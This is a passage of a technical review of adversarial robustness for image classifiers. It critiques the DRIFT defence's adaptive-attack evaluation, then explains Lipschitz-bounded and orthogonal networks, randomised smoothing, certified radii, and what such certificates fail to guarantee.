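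A theorem in the paper states that low consensus limits how often a perturbation computed on one filter fools the others. Its proof sketch is loose. To first order, the effect on another filter's loss is proportional to the cosine between the two filters' gradients, but the sketch squares the cosine without a clear reason, so 0.1 becomes 0.01. More importantly, an attacker who knows the defence would target all four filters together. If their gradients have equal length and are orthogonal, an ℓ2 attacker can follow the sum, which raises each filter's loss by half as much as an attack on that filter alone. In this linear case, the attacker needs twice the perturbation budget to raise all four losses as much as separate attacks would.

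The reported gain is much larger. On a ResNet at 4/255, filters trained without the two consensus penalties kept 3.7% accuracy under an adaptive PGD attack, while those trained with all the terms kept 53.8%. A doubled budget could explain this only if the filtered classifiers were already fairly robust at 2/255. The paper's table of attacks between filters omits the results for filters attacked with their own gradients, which would help to settle this.

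Guesmi and Shafique also report that DRIFT beats adversarial training and DiffPure, and that it processes an image in 0.4 milliseconds while DiffPure takes several seconds. Their adversarially trained ResNet had only 3.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, whereas the Swin Transformer that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested had 56.1% at the same perturbation budget, so the comparison is weak evidence that DRIFT beats adversarial training at its best. Many of the published percentages are exact multiples of 1/189, which suggests that some tests used only about 189 images.

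### What DRIFT's checks can rule out

The main adaptive attack used expectation over transformation with five random draws per step. Guesmi and Shafique also tried more draws on a vision transformer, with these results:

| ℓ∞ budget | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 82.0% | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| 2/255 | 74.6% | 64.5% | 60.8% |
| 4/255 | 57.6% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | 37.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% |

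At 4/255, increasing the number of draws from 5 to 20 removed a third of the measured robustness, and accuracy was still falling. Five draws from four filters include all four only 23% of the time, so most steps in the main test left out at least one filter. Twenty draws include all four about 99% of the time but still weight them unevenly. An attacker does not need to sample, because computing one gradient through each filter gives the exact average with less work than five draws. The 38.6% is therefore a better upper bound than the headline figure, and an exact attack might lower it further.

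Combining the averaging with BPDA weakened the attack, leaving the ResNet with 60.2% accuracy instead of 53.8%. DRIFT's filters are differentiable, so BPDA's identity approximation only discards correct gradient information. The result is evidence against the fault that Boytsov and colleagues found, where BPDA worked far better than the true gradient. The 60.2% figure should not be the main measure of robustness, because it comes from the weaker attack.

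Guesmi and Shafique also checked the gradients by finite differences, on the vision transformer. They chose a random direction v of length 1 and compared the slope that the gradient predicts, v · ∇ₓL, with the measured slope

(L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv)) / 2η

for steps η of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. Agreement would show that the computed gradient is a correct derivative, which would rule out programming errors and gradients shattered by rounding. The median discrepancy was between 0.005 and 0.008, which they describe as small.

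The discrepancy is small in absolute terms, but not relative to the slope being checked. The gradient's median length was 1.67, and a transformer of this kind normally takes 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 inputs. The typical slope along a random direction is then about 1.67/√150,528, or 0.004. The discrepancy is at least as large as this, so a gradient of zero would have passed the check about as well. Some disagreement is expected, because this check also used the BPDA approximation. A more informative check would use the exact derivative, measure the slope along the gradient itself, and report the error as a share of the slope.

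Even perfect agreement between the measured slope and the gradient would describe the loss only very close to the input. Changing every input value by 4/255 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 6, which is 600 times the largest step in the check. The steep sigmoid loss from the start of the report would easily pass the check, since its measured slope at x = 0 for a step of 0.001 is within 1% of its gradient, yet the loss rises almost to its maximum before x reaches 0.1. The plot of the loss surface is also too local. It looks smooth and nearly flat, but it covers changes of at most 3/255 in ℓ2 length along two random directions, where almost any continuous network would look flat.

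Guesmi's summary of *DRIFT* (ICLR 2026) attributes the defence's robustness to divergence between gradients, not to randomness. No independent test of the defence appears to have been published. Averaging the logits from all four filters would remove the randomness but keep the divergence, so attacking the resulting classifier with exact gradients would be one way to test the claim.

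## Lipschitz-bounded layers and randomised smoothing

Finite differences and plots of the loss surface, such as those in the DRIFT tests, examine a model at a limited number of points, and adversarial images may lie between them. A Lipschitz constant instead limits how much a function's output can change between any two inputs. If the constant is L, the output changes by at most L times the change in the input. A designer who knows L can prove that no perturbation below a certain size changes a given prediction. This proof is called a *certificate*, and it holds against all current and future attacks that stay below that size.

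### From a Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

Suppose a network has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant L, so that a perturbation δ moves its list of logits by a distance of at most L‖δ‖. To change the label, the attacker has to close the gap m between the highest logit and the next highest. The shortest way to do this is to lower the first by m/2 and raise the second by m/2, which moves the logits a distance of m/√2. The label is therefore safe from any perturbation shorter than

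r = m / (√2 · L)

A gap of 3 with L = 1 gives a radius of 2.12. The network computes the gap whenever it classifies an image, so the certificate needs only one forward pass.

Enlarging a network's logits, as distillation did, does not improve this certificate, because m and L grow by the same factor. The certificate also accounts for any sudden jump near the image. The steep sigmoid loss described earlier has a gradient of only 0.009 at the data point, which makes the point look safer than it is. Its Lipschitz constant is 50, which allows the loss to rise by as much as 5 over a step of 0.1.

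*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a gap of 10.2, which fell to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A network with a bounded Lipschitz constant had a certified radius of 0.24. A large gap is therefore evidence of robustness only if L is known to be small. The same argument works in other norms, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states a general theorem for them, but most work on Lipschitz networks concerns ℓ2.

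### Why multiplying layer bounds is loose

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* that finding the exact Lipschitz constant of an ordinary network is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large networks. An upper bound is much easier to compute, because a network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. The ℓ2 constant of a linear layer is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. ReLU has a constant of 1.

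Like the deep contractive network's layer-by-layer penalty, this bound doesn't account for later layers shrinking directions that earlier ones stretch. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product of the two layers' constants is 4. With ten such pairs, the product exceeds a million, and the certified radius is over a million times smaller than the true constant would give.

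For linear layers, this problem disappears if every weight matrix is orthogonal, meaning that it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the bound of 1 is exact. Activation functions can still loosen the bound. ReLU erases negative values and the gradients that pass through them, so designers of Lipschitz networks often replace it with MaxMin, which puts the larger value in each pair first and leaves the length of the vector unchanged.

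### From Parseval networks to exact orthogonality

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, kept the weight matrices approximately orthogonal during training. They reported that their networks matched the best accuracy of the time on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN and were more robust than ordinary networks. The method penalises the squared entries of WᵀW − I, which are all zero when the columns of W are orthonormal. With a suitable step size, a gradient step on this penalty alone changes the matrix to

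W(I + ½(I − WᵀW))

Each singular value s becomes 1.5s − 0.5s³, so a value of 0.5 rises to 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Running this to convergence after every weight update would take too much computation, so in practice training includes only a few steps. According to Brau and colleagues, this leaves the matrices close to orthogonal but without a strict bound. Small errors accumulate across layers. If 50 layers each have a largest singular value of 1.02, the product of those values is 2.7. Like the soft gradient penalties, the Parseval penalty competes with the classification loss.

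Later designs enforce the bound exactly, at least in theory. Spectral normalisation, by Miyato and co-workers, divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value. This limits the constant to 1, but the other singular values may be much smaller, so the signal can shrink from layer to layer and leave only narrow gaps between the logits. Orthogonal layers avoid this by training an unconstrained matrix and using a fixed formula to turn it into an orthogonal one. In BRONet, the network that Lai and colleagues designed, the formula is

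W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

Here V is the unconstrained matrix, with more rows than columns. W is a reflection that reverses every direction spanned by the columns of V and leaves perpendicular directions unchanged. If V is the single column (1, 1), for example, W turns (3, 1) into (−1, −3), which has the same length. For convolutions, BRONet uses a Fourier transform to turn the convolution into a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency, then applies the formula to each matrix.

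Two earlier orthogonal layers, SOC and LOT, rely on approximations that must converge. Lai and colleagues found that LOT's matrices could still be far from orthogonal after 50 iterations if training began from a common random initialisation. In that case, the network would not have the Lipschitz constant used to compute its certificates.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trains the orthogonal matrices directly. An ordinary gradient step would make a matrix non-orthogonal, so the optimiser multiplies the matrix by a small rotation. It approximates the rotation with the first few terms of a series and corrects the accumulated error at the end of each epoch.

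LipNeXt also uses no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with circular padding preserves all lengths only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and perhaps reverse its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel in each direction and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. The shifts are the network's only way to combine information from different positions before the final pooling. Without them, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 53.6% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

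The Lipschitz constant of a transformer is harder to bound. Attention layers multiply the input by functions of that same input, so their sensitivity grows without limit as the input gets larger. Researchers have designed Lipschitz substitutes for attention, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### What the constraint costs

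A network can meet a limit on L without losing accuracy by scaling down its logits, which changes no labels. It is harder to achieve wide gaps between the logits within that limit. If two images from different classes are a distance D apart, their certified radii cannot add up to more than D. The network also has to find class boundaries that leave as much room as possible on both sides, which is harder than just separating the training images.

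Lai and colleagues argue that Lipschitz networks have too little capacity to give every image a wide gap. In one of their experiments, no training image had a gap above 2.0, which corresponds to a radius of 1.41, even when the loss strongly rewarded wide gaps.

Training usually encourages wider gaps by subtracting an offset from the correct class's logit before the softmax. With an offset of √2 · L · ε, the loss stays high unless the correct class leads by more than the amount that certifies a radius of ε. BRONet's loss also gives less weight to images that already have a wide gap, so training focuses on the others. On ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 from 17.5% to 19.6% and clean accuracy from 48.8% to 49.3%.

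### Certified results in 2025 and 2026

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. It is a lower bound on true robustness, unlike robust accuracy under an attack. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at three ℓ2 radii. Cayley (2021) and AOL (2022) are earlier methods for building Lipschitz layers.

| Network | Parameters | Synthetic training images | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
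|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | No | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL | 136 million | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

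These radii are small. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 is about 0.14. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, it allows a change of about 0.0025 per value, which is less than the step between adjacent brightness levels in an ordinary 256-level image file.

LipNeXt's design accounts for a modest part of its lead. When the two models were about the same size, LipNeXt's certified accuracy was 0.6 to 3.4 points higher than BRONet's. Enlarging LipNeXt fourfold raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. Synthetic images made more difference than the choice of design, adding 12 points to BRONet's certified accuracy at 108/255. Brau and colleagues report Prach and Lampert's finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% certified accuracy, so equal gains require increasing amounts of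 new data.

Accuracy is much lower on ImageNet. The largest LipNeXt, with 2 billion parameters, classified 57.0% of clean images correctly and certified 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. BRONet, with 86 million parameters, reached 49.3% and 37.6%, and training with synthetic images raised these figures to 52.3% and 40.7%. LipNeXt's certified accuracy is therefore only half a point above the better BRONet's, although Hu and colleagues describe the lead as 3%. The advantage is clearer at a radius of 1, where a separately trained LipNeXt certified 22.4% of images and LiResNet, an earlier Lipschitz network, certified 14.2%. That LipNeXt had 41.0% clean accuracy, compared with 77.2% for the adversarially trained Swin Transformer that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested.

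### Randomised smoothing

A designer can also obtain a certificate without constraining the network at all. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter did this by adding noise to the input, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Their method turns any base classifier into a *smoothed classifier*:

1. Make many copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy.
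2. Classify every copy with the base classifier.
3. Return the most common label.
4. From the counts, calculate a value p that the probability of this label almost certainly exceeds. If p is above ½, certify an ℓ2 radius of σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. If the defender also has an upper limit q on the probability of the second most common label, the radius is (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). With q = 0.005, it rises to 1.23.

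The noisy copies of an image x form a cloud around it, and an attacker who changes x by δ shifts the whole cloud by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so most of the votes cannot change. The shift lowers the original label's probability most when the base classifier's boundary is flat and perpendicular to δ. If that boundary is a distance t from x, the label's probability is p = Φ(t/σ) before the shift and Φ((t − ‖δ‖)/σ) after it. The label therefore loses its majority when ‖δ‖ reaches t = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). For any other base classifier with the same p, the label cannot lose its majority at a smaller ‖δ‖.

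Averaging a function over Gaussian noise smooths it, however abruptly it jumps. For example, suppose a classifier with one input changes its label at 0.05, and the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.5. After smoothing, the probability of the first label falls gradually as the input grows, with a slope never steeper than 0.8. At an input of 0, this probability is Φ(0.1), or 0.54, and the certified radius is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, exactly the distance to the boundary. The certificate does not depend on the base classifier's gradient, which is zero at this input.

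Brau and colleagues express the same result as a Lipschitz bound. For any base classifier, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ times the ℓ2 change in the input. This guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier's prediction, and the base classifier may be as fragile as before. Random resizing and stochastic activation pruning also use randomness when classifying an image, but their designers offered no comparable limit on how much a perturbation could change the outcome.

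### The cost of noise and sampling

A larger σ gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also makes the images harder to classify. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of 28, about 24 times the certified radius of 1.16. Designers therefore train the base classifier on noisy images or place a denoiser, often a diffusion model, in front of it.

The probability of the majority label is unknown, so the defender has to estimate it from a sample of noisy copies. Even if all N copies receive the same label, a defender who accepts a 0.1% risk of error can claim only that the probability is at least 0.001^(1/N). With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is then 0.75 for 100 copies, 1.23 for 1,000, 1.60 for 10,000 and 1.91 for 100,000. At the larger sample sizes, increasing the radius by about a third of a unit takes ten times as many classifications.

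Hu and colleagues report that certifying one image generally takes thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes, and that most evaluations therefore cover at most 1,000 images. They also object that a 0.1% risk is too high for security-critical applications. The defender can lower this risk to any level above zero by taking more samples or accepting smaller radii, but a Lipschitz network has no sampling risk. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that the forward passes can run in parallel, and that smoothing works with more kinds of network than Lipschitz methods do and often certifies larger radii.

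*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) claims to make certification nearly ten times as fast by replacing much of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear approximation of the network. It reports 81.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3, meaning that the absolute changes to the input sum to at most 3. The best earlier result in its comparison is 29.2%. A linear approximation can miss a jump in the network's output just outside the region where it is accurate, so the 81.0% is guaranteed only if the method also bounds the approximation error.

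### Why ℓ∞ radii shrink as images grow

Smoothing with Gaussian noise certifies an ℓ2 radius r, but many attacks have an ℓ∞ budget. If each of an image's d values changes by ε, the ℓ2 length of the change is ε√d, so the ℓ2 certificate covers an ℓ∞ budget of r/√d. At r = 1.16, that budget is 5.3/255 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, but only 0.8/255 for an ImageNet photograph with 150,528.

Certifying the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 in this way requires an ℓ2 radius of about 6.1. Even with p = 0.99, that radius requires noise with σ = 2.6, which is 2.6 times the full range of pixel values. Other kinds of noise have not solved the problem. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), Yang and co-workers obtained state-of-the-art ℓ∞ certificates by converting the ℓ2 radii from Gaussian smoothing.

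The limit assumes that σ stays the same as images grow, but σ can grow too if the extra pixels repeat information. Suppose a defender enlarges an image by copying each pixel into a k × k block, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did. The classifier can average the noise over each block, so it can tolerate k times as much noise per pixel. The ℓ2 radius and √d then both grow by a factor of k, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. The limit remains a problem for larger images whose class depends on fine detail, because averaging removes that detail along with the noise.

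Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, try to certify a larger radius by measuring more about the base classifier. The standard certificate uses only the probability of each label under one noise distribution, so it must hold for the worst classifier with those probabilities. Li and colleagues also sample from a second distribution, which rules out some of those worst cases. They prove that, under what they call mild assumptions, the certified ℓ2 radius can grow in proportion to √d. That growth would offset the loss from converting the radius to ℓ∞, but the proof covers only base classifiers that meet the assumptions.

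### Reducing the dimension before smoothing

If images lie near a low-dimensional subspace, a classifier may not need the directions outside it. *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (2020) therefore proposes adding noise only within such a subspace, so that σ can be larger. The classifier must also ignore the part of its input outside the subspace, because otherwise an attacker could change the image in a direction where no noise is added.

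*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) projects the image from d values to k coordinates with a matrix Uᵀ, much as the PCA defence does. It then adds Gaussian noise to the coordinates, reconstructs a full image from them and classifies it. With 100 coordinates and σ = 0.5, the noise has a typical length of 5, compared with 28 for noise on all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. A less noisy image should be easier to classify, which raises p and therefore the certified radius.

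The projection also extends the certified region. A perturbation δ can affect the prediction only through Uᵀδ, so the certificate covers every perturbation for which ‖Uᵀδ‖ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). This region is a ball in the directions the projection keeps and is unbounded in the directions it discards.

However, adding noise to the full image and then projecting it would give coordinates with the same distribution, because projected Gaussian noise is still Gaussian with the same σ. The method is therefore equivalent to ordinary smoothing of a base classifier that starts with a projection. In the directions that the projection keeps, any extra protection comes only from a higher p.

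A subspace that represents photographs well normally includes overall changes in brightness, which an ℓ∞ attack can use. Brightening every value by ε changes the image by an ℓ2 length of ε√d, all of it within the subspace, so the guaranteed ℓ∞ budget is still r/√d. Projection typically shortens a random pattern of +ε and −ε to a length of about ε√k, but an attacker can choose a pattern that isn't random.

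*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) divides all of an image's pixels between two smaller images. One gets the two pixels on one diagonal of every 2 × 2 block, and the other gets the remaining two. The method adds noise to each image separately, enlarges both to the original size for classification, and combines the results into a single certificate.

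Suppose the defence averages the two images' label probabilities, and the correct label has probability p for each image. The attacker does best by dividing the perturbation equally between the two images. Each then receives a change of length ‖δ‖/√2, so the certified radius is √2 · σ · Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this is 1.64, compared with 1.16 for a single image.

Half an image contains less evidence, though, so p may fall. For a linear classifier with evidence spread evenly over the two halves, Φ⁻¹(p) falls by a factor of √2 and the gain disappears. The method helps when neighbouring pixels are so similar that each half is almost as easy to classify as the whole. It can also help when the number of samples limits the radius, since unanimous votes on both halves certify about √2 times the radius of a unanimous vote on the whole image.

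### What certificates leave out

The distance between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be large. Lai and colleagues tested a medium-sized BRONet on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, at the same ℓ2 radii as the certificates:

| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% |
| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% |

True robust accuracy lies between the two columns, so the uncertainty grows from 6 to 22 points as the radius increases. Part of the difference probably comes from looseness in the bound, because the gap between the logits may shrink more slowly than the Lipschitz constant allows. Some could also come from adversarial images that AutoAttack missed.

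An ℓ2 certificate also offers little protection against an ℓ∞ attacker. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 converts to an ℓ∞ budget of only 1.9/255. The large BRONet kept 68.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 and 21.0% at 8/255. Methods that certify ℓ∞ robustness directly, by tracking the range of possible values through each layer, do better at 8/255. The best in Lai and colleagues' comparison reached 35.3% certified accuracy and 52.0% clean accuracy. The leading adversarially trained network on RobustBench keeps 73.71% accuracy under attack at the same budget, more than double that certified accuracy, but its figure is not a guarantee.

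Norm-based certificates offer little assurance against changes such as rotating or shifting an image, which can alter many pixel values by a lot while leaving the content intact. Cullen and colleagues warn that users may mistake a guarantee against one kind of change for a general guarantee of security.

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A classifier that always gives the same label has an unlimited certified radius. An attacker can also start from a correctly classified image, move beyond its certified radius and reach a point where the wrong label is certified. Published certified accuracies exclude such errors because researchers know the correct labels, but a deployed system has no correct labels to check against. A certificate on an incoming image is therefore not evidence that the image is unaltered.

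Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help an attacker by showing where not to search, and recommend giving them only to trusted users. Restricting access would make little difference against a white-box attacker, who can calculate the radius directly, but could matter more for a system that otherwise returns only labels.

A robustness guarantee proved for real-number arithmetic may not hold for the program that implements it. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and co-workers found exploitable faults in the published code for GloRo, a method for training Lipschitz networks. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, even though adversarial images existed within that radius.

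Many programs estimate a matrix's largest singular value with the power method, which is a common source of error. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. If the estimates for 20 layers were each 10% too low, the certified radius would be about eight times too large. Gram iteration avoids this by approaching the value from above. LipNeXt does not need the power method, but it trains its orthogonal matrices in low-precision arithmetic, so Brau and colleagues caution that its Lipschitz constant depends on the accuracy of the whole calculation.
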